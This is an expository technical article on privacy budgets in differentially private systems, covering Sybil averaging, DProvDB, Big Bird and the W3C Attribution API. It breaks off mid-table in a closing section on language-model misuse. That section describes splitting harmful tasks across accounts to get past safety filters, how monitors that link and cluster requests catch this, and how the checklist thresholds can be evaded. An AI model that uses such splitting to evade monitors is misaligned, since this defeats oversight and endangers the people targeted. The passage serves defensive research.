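A differentially private service adds random noise to its answers, enough to hide whether any one person's records are in the data. Kifer, Messing and colleagues (2020), in *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems*, give the formal definition. Let D and D′ be two data sets that are identical except that one of them also contains all the records of one person. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible answers,

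Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

When δ is zero, adding or removing the person's records changes the probability of any answer by at most a factor of e^ε, or about 10% at ε = 0.1. The term δ is a very small allowance for rare outcomes that exceed this limit, and some kinds of noise require it. Below, δ is zero unless the text gives a value.

Kifer and colleagues explain ε by what an observer could do with the answer. Suppose the observer wants to know whether a certain person is in the data and accepts a 5% risk of wrongly concluding that an absent person is there. The chance of detecting someone who is present is then at most 5% times e^ε, which is 5.5% at ε = 0.1, 8.2% at ε = 0.5 and 13.6% at ε = 1. At ε = 3 the limit reaches 100%, so it no longer restricts detection.

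The definition covers only the effect of one person's records. A study may find that people who like certain pages tend to vote a certain way, and anyone can apply that finding to a person who was never in the data. A designer must also decide what counts as one record. When Facebook released statistics on shared web addresses, it protected single actions, such as one click, because it could not yet protect everything a user had done. If each action has ε = 0.001, a user with 1,000 actions has protection similar to ε = 1, and one with 3,000 has protection similar to ε = 3.

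Privacy losses add up across answers, a property known as composition, and a privacy budget caps their sum. Suppose a service releases one answer at ε₁ and another at ε₂, each with independent noise. The probability of seeing both is the product of two probabilities. Adding or removing one person changes these by factors of at most e^ε₁ and e^ε₂, so it changes the product by at most e^(ε₁+ε₂). This holds even when the analyst chooses the second question after reading the first answer. If K analysts each receive answers with a total privacy loss of ε and pool them, the combined loss can reach Kε.

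### A hundred accounts ask for the same count

Suppose a hospital's database contains 1,000 patients with a certain diagnosis, and an analyst asks how many there are. One person's records change the count by at most one. The service adds Laplace noise, which takes the value z with a probability density proportional to e^(−ε|z|). Changing the true count by one changes the probability density of any noisy count by a factor of at most e^ε, so the noisy count satisfies the definition of ε-differential privacy. The standard deviation of the noise is √2/ε, or about 14 at ε = 0.1, so the analyst might see 988 or 1,017.

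Now suppose the service gives every account its own budget of 0.1 and draws new noise for each. An actor uses K accounts to ask for the count and averages the answers. The errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the average falls to 14.1/√K, while the total privacy loss rises to 0.1·K.

| Accounts | Standard deviation of the average | Total ε | Chance that the average rounds to the true count |
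|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.1 | 0.1 | 5% |
| 10 | 4.5 | 1 | 9% |
| 100 | 1.4 | 10 | 28% |
| 1,000 | 0.45 | 100 | 74% |
| 10,000 | 0.14 | 1,000 | over 99.9% |

With a hundred accounts, each account stays within its limit, but the total ε of 10 is far too high for the guarantee to rule anything out. The actor still misses the exact count most of the time, because ε limits what any attack can reveal, and averaging reveals less than that limit allows. With 10,000 accounts, which cost $10,000 at a dollar each, the noise gives almost no protection. The actor can then compare two such counts, as in the LinkedIn example, and learn about one patient.

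The service can prevent this by storing the first noisy count and returning it to everyone who asks. Averaging a hundred copies of 1,017 still gives 1,017, so the standard deviation remains 14 however many accounts the actor has. The total loss also remains 0.1, because under another property of differential privacy, nobody can increase the loss by processing a released answer without going back to the data.

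LinkedIn's system produces the same effect by deriving the noise from a secret key, the question and the date, so all analysts who ask the same question on the same day see the same numbers. But a service can reuse an answer only when it recognises the question, so an analyst who rewords it, or who asks about smaller groups that add up to the same total, receives new noise. LinkedIn's partners use interfaces that prevent arbitrary rewording. The noise also changes every day because the data may have changed. If the data stay the same for 30 days, an analyst can average 30 answers. Rogers and colleagues set the noise so that this average would round to the true count only about 11% of the time.

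Counting every query against one budget also handles reworded questions. If the total budget is 1 and each answer uses 0.1, the service gives ten answers and refuses the eleventh, no matter who asks or what they ask. The hundred accounts then get ten noisy counts between them, and the average of those counts is off by about 4.5. Combining the two methods is better still. The service uses 0.1 of the budget for the first count, repeats that count without using any more, and has 0.9 left for other questions.

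### One budget for everybody or one for each analyst

According to Kifer and colleagues, only a single global budget gives an overall guarantee that depends on mathematics alone. The guarantee holds even if all users pool everything they have received to expose one person. They suggest that a service with a shared budget should also show its answers to all users, since each answer uses up some of the budget they share.

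The disadvantage is that a global budget runs out quickly. Each research group needs some minimum accuracy, and more accurate answers use more ε. If the total ε is 1 and a typical group needs five statistics at 0.1 each, two groups use up the whole budget and a third gets nothing. Waiting doesn't restore the budget as long as the data stay the same. *DProvDB* (Zhang and He, 2023) reports an experiment in which two analysts each had 4,000 questions about a data set of 45,224 people. A system with one overall budget, new noise for every answer and no stored results ran out of budget after answering very few of them.

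Kifer and colleagues describe an alternative for groups that have no reason to talk to one another, such as research teams at different universities. Each group gets its own budget, which limits what it can learn by itself, and signs a contract not to share results. If K groups, each with a budget of ε, break the contract and combine their results, the privacy loss can reach Kε. This is a reasonable risk with ten universities that the data holder knows and could sue. It makes little sense for a service with open sign-up, because the data holder can't enforce a contract against an invented person.

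For practical reasons, LinkedIn gave each analyst a separate budget and assumed that analysts would not collude. Rogers and colleagues feared that, with a small ε, an analyst might exhaust the budget with a single top-ten list. They recorded how much analysts used the system, then chose monthly limits that would leave more than 93% of analysts unaffected. The main limit was 3,000 units, roughly one for each item or count returned, and each unit corresponded to ε = 0.15.

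Simple addition gives a monthly loss of 450. This upper limit is often much too high because many small losses rarely all point in the same direction. A sharper formula gives ε = 34.9 if δ is 7 in a billion. Even that is far above 3, so the general guarantee is weak here. Rogers and colleagues justified their settings by calculating how often particular attacks, such as averaging over 30 days, would succeed. They added other safeguards, such as using only a sample of the data.

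By the same formula, five colluding analysts would have a combined ε of about 101. They could divide up different questions and pool the answers, though asking the same question on the same day would not reduce the noise. Only a group of trusted partners had access at the time, so it is easier to assume they would not collude. Rogers and colleagues also mention a stricter variant in which all analysts at one company share a budget. The monthly reset is better justified than most because the system deletes data after 30 days.

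A data holder can also avoid live queries. Kifer and colleagues suggest collecting the likely uses of the data in advance and publishing one set of noisy tables that serves most of them. The privacy loss is then fixed at publication, and extra accounts are useless because everyone already has the same tables. Researchers can't get answers to questions the tables don't cover.

### Giving analysts related noise

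Storing one answer for everybody works well if all users are entitled to the same accuracy, but many organisations want to give their own staff more accurate answers than outside researchers. If the service draws separate noise for each group, people can pool the different versions and average out the noise. Zhang and He observe that when analysts with budgets ε₁ to εₙ collude, their total privacy loss is at least the largest of these budgets and at most their sum. Their system, DProvDB, is designed to reduce the loss to the largest single budget.

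Suppose a staff member may see a count with a standard deviation of 10, and 99 outside accounts may see it with a standard deviation of 14.1. If the noise in each answer were independent, combining all 100 answers could reduce the standard deviation to about 1.4. DProvDB instead computes the true count once, adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10, and keeps the result as a hidden master copy. It then adds further noise to that copy for each outsider. Variances (squared standard deviations) of independent noise add up, so adding noise with a variance of 100 to the master copy's 100 gives each outsider's answer a standard deviation of √200, or 14.1. Pooling the answers can cancel the extra noise, but not the master copy's noise, which they all share.

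For a single query, the answer to analyst i is (ε_i, δ)-differentially private. All the answers together are (ε_max, δ)-differentially private, where ε_max is the largest of the individual budgets.

The master copy can also become more accurate over time. In an example from the paper, Alice asks a question at 0.5 and Bob asks one at 0.3, and the system answers both from a master copy that used 0.5 of the privacy budget. When Bob later asks for an answer at 0.7, the system uses another 0.2 to make a new estimate, merges it with the old copy, and answers Alice's next request, at 0.6, from the improved copy. Four answers with independent noise would have used 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.7 + 0.6 = 2.1. DProvDB uses 0.7, although the merged copy is slightly less accurate than one made at 0.7 from the start.

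Each master copy is a table of counts for certain attributes, such as age and education, which Zhang and He call a view. The saving applies only to questions the same view can answer. Privacy losses from different views add up, so the system also keeps a ledger with a row for each analyst and a column for each view, and caps every row, every column and the whole ledger. If all analysts collude, their total loss is at most the cap on the whole ledger, and registering more accounts does not raise this limit. Zhang and He treat this as a fallback because they assume their analysts have a legal duty not to share results.

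The guarantee is weaker for a coalition that holds only the less accurate answers. Zhang and He describe each outsider's extra noise as independent of the others'. In the example above, the 99 outside accounts could therefore average their answers and get a standard deviation of 10.05, almost as accurate as the master copy. They would benefit from accuracy that the service had spent privacy budget to give a staff member. The total privacy loss stays within the overall cap, but the weakness matters when an actor can easily get many low-level accounts but no high-level one.

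*Private Lossless Multiple Release* (Andersson, Retschmeier and colleagues, 2025) closed this gap. Its definition requires each answer to have exactly the same distribution as if it were the only one released at its privacy level. It also requires that in any set of answers, once the most accurate one is known, the others depend only on it and on random noise. Any coalition therefore learns exactly as much as its most accurate answer reveals, even if users outside the coalition hold more accurate ones.

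They measure the loss with a parameter ρ, from a variant of differential privacy suited to Gaussian noise. A count released at level ρ has noise with variance 1/(2ρ), so a higher ρ means a more accurate and less private answer. The method must handle requests in any order:

1. The service first releases a count with a variance of 200, which costs ρ = 0.0025.
2. Someone entitled to a variance of 100 then asks for the same count. The service makes a new estimate, also with a variance of 200, and averages it with the first. The average has a variance of 100, and the total cost is 0.005, exactly what a single release at that accuracy would have cost.
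3. A third person is entitled to a variance of 150. The service takes the midpoint of the two stored answers and adds new noise with a standard deviation of 5. The result has a variance of 150 and gives nothing extra to anyone who combines it with either of the others.

Another account at an existing level receives the same stored answer, so the 99 outsiders would all see the same number and remain at 14.1.

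The service has to keep its past answers, though it needs only the two closest in accuracy to produce a new one. The method works with Gaussian, Laplace and Poisson noise. Andersson and colleagues leave open whether it can work for the exponential mechanism, which selects the top items from a list. LinkedIn uses this kind of mechanism for its lists of popular articles, so it could not adopt the method for them as it stands. A cruder approach works for any mechanism. The service prepares independent answers at ε = 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, and gives each analyst the most accurate one they are entitled to. If someone collects all four, the total privacy loss is 1.5, less than twice the 0.8 from the most accurate answer alone.

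These savings apply only to repeated requests for the same statistic. Requests for different statistics still add to the total, so the service still needs a cap on everything it releases.

### How separate budgets can fail without collusion

*Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that separate budgets can be unsafe even when analysts keep their results to themselves. The paper deals mainly with a browser standard for measuring advertising, but its proofs use a general model that covers many other systems.

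In the model, several queriers ask questions of one database, and each has a budget of ε. At each time step, new data may arrive, and they may depend on earlier answers to any of the queriers. Each querier then chooses a question based only on its own past answers, which rules out deliberate collusion. The system answers if the querier's own budget and any shared limit both allow it, and otherwise refuses. To measure the leak, Tholoniat and colleagues compare a run in which a certain person's record enters the database with one in which it does not. A per-querier guarantee would mean that whatever one querier sees is at most e^ε times as likely in either run as in the other.

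The guarantee holds for a single querier but can fail with several if their results influence the new data. Suppose ten advertisers each ask how many people have bought a rare product. The true number is 1 if Maria's purchase is in the data and 0 otherwise. Each advertiser uses ε = 1, so the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4. Any advertiser who sees a number above one half runs an advertisement, which leads one more person to buy the product. Each advertiser's chance of seeing such a number is 30% without Maria's record and 70% with it, so about three new buyers appear without her record and about seven with it.

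An eleventh advertiser now asks for the same count and also spends ε = 1. The true number is about 3 without Maria's record and about 8 with it. The budget allows for her record changing the count by one, but the actual change is about five. The information reached the eleventh advertiser through the purchases, without any of the ten advertisers telling it anything.

Tholoniat and colleagues calculate the loss for this construction. With n other queriers, it reaches ε + nε′, where

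ε′ = ln[(p + (1 − p)e^ε) / (pe^ε + 1 − p)] and p = ½e^(−ε/2).

For ε = 1, ε′ is about 0.37, so ten other queriers raise the eleventh querier's loss from 1 to 4.7. For ε = 0.1 and a hundred other queriers, the loss is 0.59, almost six times the budget.

A shared limit can cause a similar failure even if the data never change. Operators often add one on top of the separate budgets to guard against collusion. Suppose ten analysts each have a budget of 1, with a shared limit of 7.4. The database again contains one matching record or none. Each analyst uses 0.5 on a first noisy count, and those whose result is above one half use another 0.4 on a follow-up question. The first round uses 5 of the shared 7.4, leaving 2.4, which is enough for six follow-up questions.

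An eleventh analyst then asks a question that would use 0.4 of the privacy budget. The service refuses it if six or more of the other ten asked a follow-up, which happens about 15% of the time if the person's record is absent and 66% if it is present. A refusal is therefore about 4.4 times as likely when the record is present, which corresponds to a privacy loss of 1.5. This refusal alone puts the eleventh analyst over a personal limit of 1, even though they received no answer about the data.

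The general theorem applies when the shared limit is below the sum of the separate budgets and there are enough other queriers (at least 18 for ε = 1). Under these conditions, the privacy loss to one querier can again exceed ε by an amount that grows in proportion to the number of others. Some systems hide refusals by leaving out people whose budget has run out and returning a noisy answer about the rest, but Tholoniat and colleagues show that these omissions change the answer enough to reveal the same information.

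These theorems prove that bad cases exist, but they don't measure how much leaks in ordinary use. The queriers in the proofs behave in the way that reveals the most about one person, and the full proofs are in an appendix that has not been peer reviewed. Still, a privacy guarantee is supposed to cover the worst case, and the behaviour in both examples is ordinary, since advertisers act on their results and analysts ask follow-up questions when a number looks interesting.

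The results affect two of the systems above. DProvDB combines a cap for each analyst with a cap for the whole ledger, and Tholoniat and colleagues include it among the designs whose proofs did not account for how such limits interact. Its guarantee for each analyst can therefore fail when the overall cap causes refusals, but the overall cap remains valid. LinkedIn's system is meant to help marketers write posts that members will read, so one marketer's results can influence the reading data that another marketer later queries.

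Separate budgets would be sound if each querier worked on completely separate data and no shared limit ever blocked a question. Tholoniat and colleagues consider this almost certainly unattainable, and they advise against loosening shared limits to achieve it, because that would weaken the protection against real collusion. A global budget needs neither condition, because it limits what all the answers reveal together, including anything that passes from one querier to another through new data or refusals. The operator can still use separate budgets to ration access and stop one user from taking everything, as long as the privacy guarantee is based on the global total. However, anyone with enough accounts can try to exhaust that total.

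## Preventing attackers from exhausting a shared budget

A global privacy budget limits what all users together can learn, but it also lets each user use up what the others need. Budget depletion means using up a shared budget so that the service refuses legitimate users. For example, if a hospital database has a total budget of 1 and uses 0.1 on each answer, an attacker with ten accounts can exhaust it by asking one question from each and ignoring the answers. If each account costs $1, the attacker can lock out every researcher for $10 until the data change.

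Query auditing, an older way of protecting databases, has a similar weakness. The database gives exact answers, records them, and refuses any question whose answer, combined with earlier ones, would expose one person. Suppose someone asks for the total salary of everyone in a department except Carol. The database answers because the group is large, but it must then refuse to give any user the department's full total, an ordinary statistic, because subtraction would reveal Carol's salary. Keeping a separate record for each user would let the others get the full total, but anyone with two accounts could then get both totals.

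The most detailed defence so far is Big Bird, the budget manager that Tholoniat and colleagues designed for measuring online advertising. They know of no earlier work that treats privacy budgets as a target for denial of service (making a system unavailable) and protects them against Sybil identities.

### Who takes part in the Attribution API

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) develops technical standards for the web. W3C's *Attribution Level 1* (2026) is a draft standard for a browser interface, the Attribution API. It would let advertisers count how many people bought something after seeing an advertisement, without following anyone from site to site. The parties are:

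- **Impression sites**, which show advertisements and ask the browser to remember them. An impression is one showing of an advertisement.
- **Conversion sites**, usually the advertisers' own shops, which ask the browser for a report when someone buys something.
- **Intermediaries**, the advertising companies that do either job for other sites.
- **The browser**, which matches purchases with earlier impressions and keeps the privacy budgets.
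- **An aggregation service**, which adds up encrypted reports from many browsers and returns noisy totals.

For each impression, the browser stores the site that showed it, the time, the shops that may measure it, and its column in the advertiser's results table. The browser also stores how much of each budget remains for each epoch, a one-week period that starts at a random hour in each browser. The random start spreads the errors from exhausted budgets evenly across the results.

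The browser always returns a report, and encryption hides its contents from the shop. If no impression matches or the budget has run out, the report contains only zeros. A shop therefore can't tell that an attacker has emptied the budget. It sees lower totals, which make its advertisements look less effective than they were.

### Charging nothing when there is nothing to reveal

The draft's accounting comes from *Cookie Monster* (Tholoniat, Kostopoulou and colleagues, 2024). Each browser keeps its own budgets and deducts from them when it creates a report, before the aggregation service computes any total. The formal basis is individual differential privacy, which gives each device a separate guarantee and bases the deduction on the data that device holds.

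Suppose Ann sees an advertisement for running shoes in week 1 and buys a pair in week 4. The shop asks for a report covering all four weeks. Ann's browser searches each week for relevant impressions, finds one in week 1, and charges only that week's budget. If she had bought the shoes without seeing an advertisement, the report would have cost nothing. For a week with a relevant impression, the charge is at most

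(value / maximum value) · ε,

where ε is the privacy loss the shop requests, the value is what the shop assigns to this purchase, and the maximum is the largest value any report in the same total may contain. A purchase worth 75 out of a maximum of 150, at ε = 0.2, costs 0.1.

A central budget would charge every query as if it affected everyone. Charging by device uses much less of the budget because most impressions never lead to a purchase. A shop that has used up its budget on Ann's device can also still learn from other people's devices. The browser must keep the remaining budget secret, since a visible charge would reveal that Ann had seen the advertisement.

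Cookie Monster gave each querying site its own budget, which, as the previous section explained, cannot guarantee an overall limit. Adding a global budget on each device guarantees that limit, but attackers can exhaust it. Any website can use the interface, and the only identity it needs is a domain name. If the global budget is 8 and each site may use 1, a malicious site can automatically redirect a visitor through eight domains it owns and use up the budget in one visit. Honest shops then get zeros for that week's impressions.

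Tholoniat and colleagues considered three simpler defences. The browser could limit the number of requests, but most honest requests use none of the privacy budget, and a site can't know beforehand which ones will. The browser could instead limit budget use per hour or per day, but a patient attacker would spread its use over time, while a small advertiser may have good reason to use its whole budget in one burst. Limiting the total used after each click is closest to their design, but a single site that the same person uses often could still exhaust the budget over many clicks.

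### Big Bird's quotas

An honest measurement starts with a visit to a site that shows an advertisement and ends with a later visit to a shop. Big Bird limits how much budget any one site can use in either role, and how many sites a single user action can bring in. The browser does the following:

1. When the user clicks or takes another deliberate action, the browser starts a list of the sites that use the interface as a result. The list may hold κ sites, where κ is 2 or 3, and the browser ignores any others until the next action. This leaves room for an honest link that passes through a redirect or two.
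2. When a site saves an impression, the browser notes which user action led to it. A report that results from the same action cannot use that impression.
3. When a shop requests a report, the browser takes each epoch separately, finds the matching impressions and calculates the charge.
4. It checks four kinds of budget for that epoch: the querying site's own budget, the global budget, the conversion site's quota, and the quota of every impression site with a matching impression.
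5. If all of them have enough left, the browser deducts the charge from each. If any one falls short, it leaves that epoch out of the report and charges nothing.

The quotas use the same units as the privacy budgets, but they exist only to protect the global budget. In an example from the paper, a user sees one advertisement on a news site in week 1 and another on a blog in week 2, then buys shoes in week 3. The shop and its advertising company each request a report that uses 0.1 of the budget in each week with a relevant impression. In week 1, the global budget falls from 4 to 3.8, the shop's quota from 0.75 to 0.55, and the news site's quota from 2 to 1.8. The blog's quota for week 1 stays at 2. Week 2 is the same with the two sites reversed, and the reports use no budget in week 3 because it contains no relevant impressions.

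The browser has to handle epochs separately to preserve the privacy guarantee. If exhausting a quota in week 1 also removed week 2 from the report, the user's activity in one week would affect what the report revealed about another.

To size the quotas, the browser's developer estimates normal use. Let ε_q be each querying site's budget, and let r be the share of such a budget that an intermediary may spend at one shop. In one epoch on one device, N conversion sites and M impression sites normally use some budget, and up to n conversion sites draw on the same impression site. Then

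conversion-site quota = (1 + r) · ε_q,

impression-site quota = n · (1 + r) · ε_q,

global budget = max(N, n·M) · (1 + r) · ε_q.

Setting N, M and n to their 85th percentiles in the paper's advertising data (N = 4, M = 2, n = 4) gives a global budget of 8 when ε_q = 1 and r = 0. Using the 99th percentiles raises the budget to 32, so accommodating the heaviest users means a much weaker privacy guarantee for everyone.

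### Why damage grows with clicks

In one example, the global budget is 8, each querying site may spend 1, the conversion-site quota is 1, the impression-site quota is 2, and κ is 2. The attacker owns 25 domains. Honest impressions on the device list the shops that may measure them, so the attacker can use only impressions that its own domains saved.

| Clicks by one visitor in the week | Budget drained without quotas | Most the attacker can drain with quotas |
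|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 |
| 5 | 8 | 8 |

With quotas, the first click can only save impressions. Each later click lets two more domains request reports, and each can spend 1. The column would be the same if the attacker owned 1,000 domains, because the visitor's clicks limit how many domains can take part. If a million people each click once, the attacker empties all of their budgets without quotas and none with them. But people who use a site every day can easily click five times in a week, so a popular site can still do serious damage.

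The resilience theorem generalises this in three steps. First, an attacker can drain no more from one device in one epoch than the smaller of two limits: the combined quotas of the attacker's active impression sites and those of the attacker's active conversion sites. Second, each user action activates at most κ new sites, so the amount drained grows at most in proportion to the number of actions. Third, each device can contribute only a limited amount to any total, so the error in an honest advertiser's total grows at most in proportion to the number of device-epochs the attacker has drained.

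The theorem assumes that the browser can recognise deliberate actions, but it assumes nothing about the attacker's knowledge or normal traffic patterns. An invisible frame that tricks people into clicking, or a site that attracts enough real users and clicks, would weaken the protection. Tholoniat and colleagues exclude bots that invent purchases, since these corrupt the totals without using up real users' budgets. The protection also covers only shops and publishers that do not work with the attacker, directly or indirectly. For example, a malicious advertising company could exhaust the quota of a news site that carries its advertisements. This would harm everyone measuring impressions on that site but leave the global budget available to others.

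### Results under attack

Tholoniat and colleagues tested Big Bird on 30 days of traffic from the advertising company Criteo. The published data contain only a sample of the impressions, so they reconstructed a realistic spread across devices. The resulting dataset had 1.4 million devices, 4.6 million impressions and 5.6 million purchases or other conversions. The honest users were 526 advertisers, each with at least 100 conversions a day. Each advertiser counted conversions in five groups, with a typical error of about 5%.

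The simulated attacker owned 25 domains and received the traffic of the ten busiest sites. A crude attack that named all the domains in every request failed, because a single exhausted quota blocks the whole deduction from the budget. The main tests used two stronger attackers, one that picked some of its domains at random and one that knew exactly how much of every quota remained on every device. The comparison systems had either no global budget or a global budget without quotas. All three columns show the median error in the advertisers' counts.

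| Attack | No global budget | Global budget without quotas | Big Bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Random choice of domains | 5.2% | 48.5% | 5.5% |
| Full knowledge of quotas | 5.2% | about 48% | 28.6% |

Without a global budget, attackers have nothing to exhaust, but users have no overall privacy guarantee. Big Bird keeps that guarantee and prevents almost all of the damage from the random attacker, but less than half of the error added by the fully informed attacker.

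Tholoniat and colleagues regard full knowledge as a worst case that real attackers probably can't reach. The random attacker may be weaker than real ones, though. W3C notes that some sites can recognise the same person across many domains, for example through a login or an e-mail address. The operator of such sites could track how much budget its own domains had used, which would make its attack stronger than the random attacker's but weaker than the fully informed attacker's. Allowing only one site per click reduces the error caused by the fully informed attacker to 10.0%, but honest links that involve two sites may then fail to register.

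Extra domains helped the attackers little. The random attacker raised the error from 5.2% with five domains to 6.4% with 100. The fully informed attacker reached 29.4% with ten domains and gained nothing from more, since ten used up the available budget. Traffic mattered much more to the fully informed attacker. The error fell from 29.0% to 10.9% when it controlled the sites ranked 41st to 50th instead of the top ten.

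Smaller quotas block more reports from honest advertisers. With no attack, an impression-site quota of 0.5 blocked 16.2% of reports and raised the median error to 14.0%. A quota of 1 blocked 0.8%, and a quota of 2 or more blocked less than 0.002%. (The advertisers' own budgets blocked another 2.8%, as they would in any of these systems.) But larger quotas let an attacker use more of the shared budget. Under the random attack, the median error was 12.5% with a quota of 3 and about 20% with a quota of 5. Quotas between 1 and 2 worked well both with and without the attack, although the sizing formula gave 4.

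The evidence comes from one data set, and the designers simulated the attacks themselves. The data cover only one intermediary's traffic, so real devices probably use more budget. The test also renewed budgets every day. The standard renews them every week, which gives an attacker more clicks in each epoch. Browser makers would need to measure normal weekly use before choosing the limits.

### Adoption in the standard

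The working group adopted Big Bird's algorithm to solve a problem that the draft's editors had said must be settled before wider review. Two of Big Bird's authors also edit the specification, so its adoption is not an independent test of the algorithm.

The draft of 10 September 2026 contains a budget for each conversion site, a global budget and quotas for impression sites, but no separate quota for conversion sites. Intermediaries have no budgets of their own in this version and draw on the budget of the site where the purchase takes place, so that budget provides much of the protection that the missing quota would. It is a looser limit, however, because when a report covers only one epoch, the browser deducts no more than half as much from the site's budget as from the global one. The draft's rule for user actions is stricter than Big Bird's usual setting. The first site to use the interface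 after a click uses up that click, and no other site can use the interface in the same tab until the user acts again.

W3C and Big Bird also give the global budget different roles. Big Bird (Tholoniat et al.) proposes it as the foundation of the privacy guarantee because it is the only limit that holds without assumptions about how sites interact. W3C treats the site budgets as the main protection and the global budget as a fallback against coordinated sites, since a budget large enough for many sites cannot protect anyone well by itself. W3C's concern is borne out at ε = 8, where an observer who starts with even odds could be right up to 99.97% of the time about whether someone is in the data, so the budget guarantees almost no protection. The site budgets give a stronger guarantee, but only under assumptions that W3C accepts do not hold in practice.

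The specification is still a working draft that W3C may change or withdraw. It is now open to wider industry review, the trade publication Digiday reports, and representatives of Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla have contributed to it. Digiday also reports that W3C overruled formal objections to the working group's charter from critics who saw conflicts of interest among the proposal's backers. *WG New Spec*, a design review record from W3C's Technical Architecture Group, shows that the Chromium, Mozilla and WebKit projects had worked on early code for private attribution, but it listed no public trackers for implementing the new standard. Big Bird runs in a Firefox prototype.

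### What other services need before they can copy this

A quota that resists Sybil identities has to depend on an event that attackers can't easily produce in large numbers. An attacker can register another domain for a few dollars, but needs a site that people want to use to get a real person to visit and click. The browser also runs on the user's device, so it can detect whether the click happened. Because each device has its own budget, a bot that clicks all day on the attacker's computer uses up only that computer's budget.

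A central database lacks this last protection, because every account draws on the same total. Its operator can still allocate budget based on a scarce event outside the system, such as an ethics committee's approval of a research project. With a total budget of 1, the hospital could reserve 0.1 for each of eight approved projects and leave 0.2 for everyone else. An actor with a thousand unapproved accounts could then use up only the 0.2. However, some of the reserved budget may go unused, and honest researchers without approval remain exposed to the attack. The approvals must also be hard to fake, and the committee must not approve the same group's project eight times under different names.

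Verified identity or payment can play the same role, although rented credentials and stolen cards weaken both.

Some services have no suitable event. A script can send any amount of text to a language model provider that accepts anonymous or free accounts, and nothing in a request proves that a person made an effort to send it. The same is true of an open leaderboard or a public query page with free registration. Attackers can easily exhaust a shared cap on such a service, including a cap on requests about one topic, which a later section discusses. For public statistics, the operator can instead publish one set of noisy tables in advance, which leaves no budget to exhaust.

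## Pooling requests by topic to detect a task split among accounts

A service that cannot link accounts can still look for requests that fit together, mainly to defend against tasks split among accounts. Suppose a criminal wants to trick a bank's customers into giving up their passwords. One account asks a language model for a login page, another for a polite e-mail about resetting a password, and a third for a program that sends e-mail to a list of addresses. Web designers, customer service teams and newsletter editors ask for the same things every day, but the danger comes from one person having all three answers.

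### What one request or one account reveals

A filter that reads one request at a time sees little evidence that the request is part of a harmful task. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) generated 50 hard biology questions that safety-trained models refuse. GPT-5 answered about 1% of the questions when asked directly, but 48% of the pieces when the questions were split up. They then tested whether Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, could tell these pieces from pieces of biology questions that models answer without objection. Its AUC was 0.60, meaning it had a 60% chance of rating a random harmful piece as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. Training the classifier on similar pieces raised the AUC to 0.76.

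Reading whole conversations helps only if the actor keeps the task in one conversation. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested two harmful projects on nine models and counted a run as successful if the attacker obtained at least half of the project's components. The success rate was 18.7% when one message contained all the steps, 26% when the steps followed one another in the same conversation, and 37.4% when each step had its own conversation. Splitting gave the attacker no meaningful advantage on two of the nine models.

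A monitor can cover separate conversations by keeping a history for each account. Brown and colleagues first tried reading each user's most recent requests, but harmless filler displaced the harmful pieces. They then kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests, however old. In simulated histories of 10 to 400 requests, a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters reached an AUC of 0.86 with this selection and 0.71 without it. The specially trained Llama Guard improved only from 0.76 to 0.79. Large amounts of filler still made the monitor flag many more harmless users.

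Isak and Dressman keep a checklist instead. Experts list the components that each kind of attack needs, and the monitor ticks off a component when an account obtains it. Ticks are permanent, so filler requests cannot erase them, and repeating a request adds nothing. The monitor flags an account when it holds a set share of the components for any one attack. If an attack has ten components and the threshold is six, three accounts can split all ten between them as four, three and three without any of them being flagged.

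Both designs therefore depend on a stable identity. Isak and Dressman assume that the attacker does not spread activity over several accounts, and leave other ways of linking activity for future work. Brown and colleagues likewise assume that the provider can trace all of a user's queries to one identifier. They acknowledge that a determined attacker could rotate accounts, but argue that this costs money and may itself look unusual, and that providers could raise the cost by verifying identities or payments.

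### A monitor that reads across accounts

Davis Brown and a partly different group removed the assumption a year later. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, let the attacker open any number of accounts. They cite a real case from 2025, in which attackers used Claude against about thirty targets and divided the operation into small tasks that looked defensive. Anthropic found the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions. The proposed monitor does this automatically, while the requests are still arriving:

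1. **Score.** A standard monitor, which is a language model that reads only the current conversation, rates how suspicious it is from 0 to 1.
2. **Embed.** Another model turns the conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar content get similar lists.
3. **Assign.** The monitor compares the embedding with the centre of each existing cluster of conversations. The clusters contain conversations from all users. If no centre is close enough, the conversation starts a new cluster. Otherwise it joins the nearest one and moves the centre slightly. The monitor merges clusters that repeatedly attract the same conversations.
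4. **Keep.** Each cluster has a store of its suspicious conversations, sorted by score and without exact duplicates.
5. **Escalate.** The monitor calls for a closer look when the current conversation scores high but not high enough for immediate refusal, or when the cluster has collected enough evidence from other sessions.
6. **Judge.** A language model reads the current conversation beside the most suspicious ones in the cluster, labelled by session, and allows or refuses the request. Its instructions tell it to give more weight to steps that fit together across sessions than to repetition within one.

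To decide whether a cluster has enough evidence, the monitor adds up its k highest scores and compares the sum with a threshold. It also requires k earlier conversations above a minimum score. Suppose k is 5, the minimum score is 0.4 and the sum must reach 2.5. Five conversations that score 0.5 each would all pass a standard monitor that refuses at 0.8, but together they trigger a review. (These values are illustrative. Brown and colleagues set theirs on separate data.)

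Clustering reduces the number of comparisons the monitor has to make. Checking every pair among a million past conversations would take about 500 billion comparisons, and checking a new conversation against each of them would take a million. If the past conversations form 10,000 clusters, the monitor can place a new one with 10,000 comparisons. Only escalated requests wait for the language model that reads across accounts. About 99% of requests took almost the same time as with the standard monitor alone, and the remaining 1% were delayed.

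### How much the monitor caught

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on 50 computer security exercises, which their policy treated as forbidden. On ten hard exercises, a weaker model solved none by itself but about 37% when it gave pieces of the task, with their purpose hidden, to a stronger model. The researchers mixed the attack conversations with recorded conversations from coding and web-browsing agents. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests, and they counted a harmless conversation as a false alarm if the monitor refused anything in it.

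| Harmless traffic, relative to attack traffic | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
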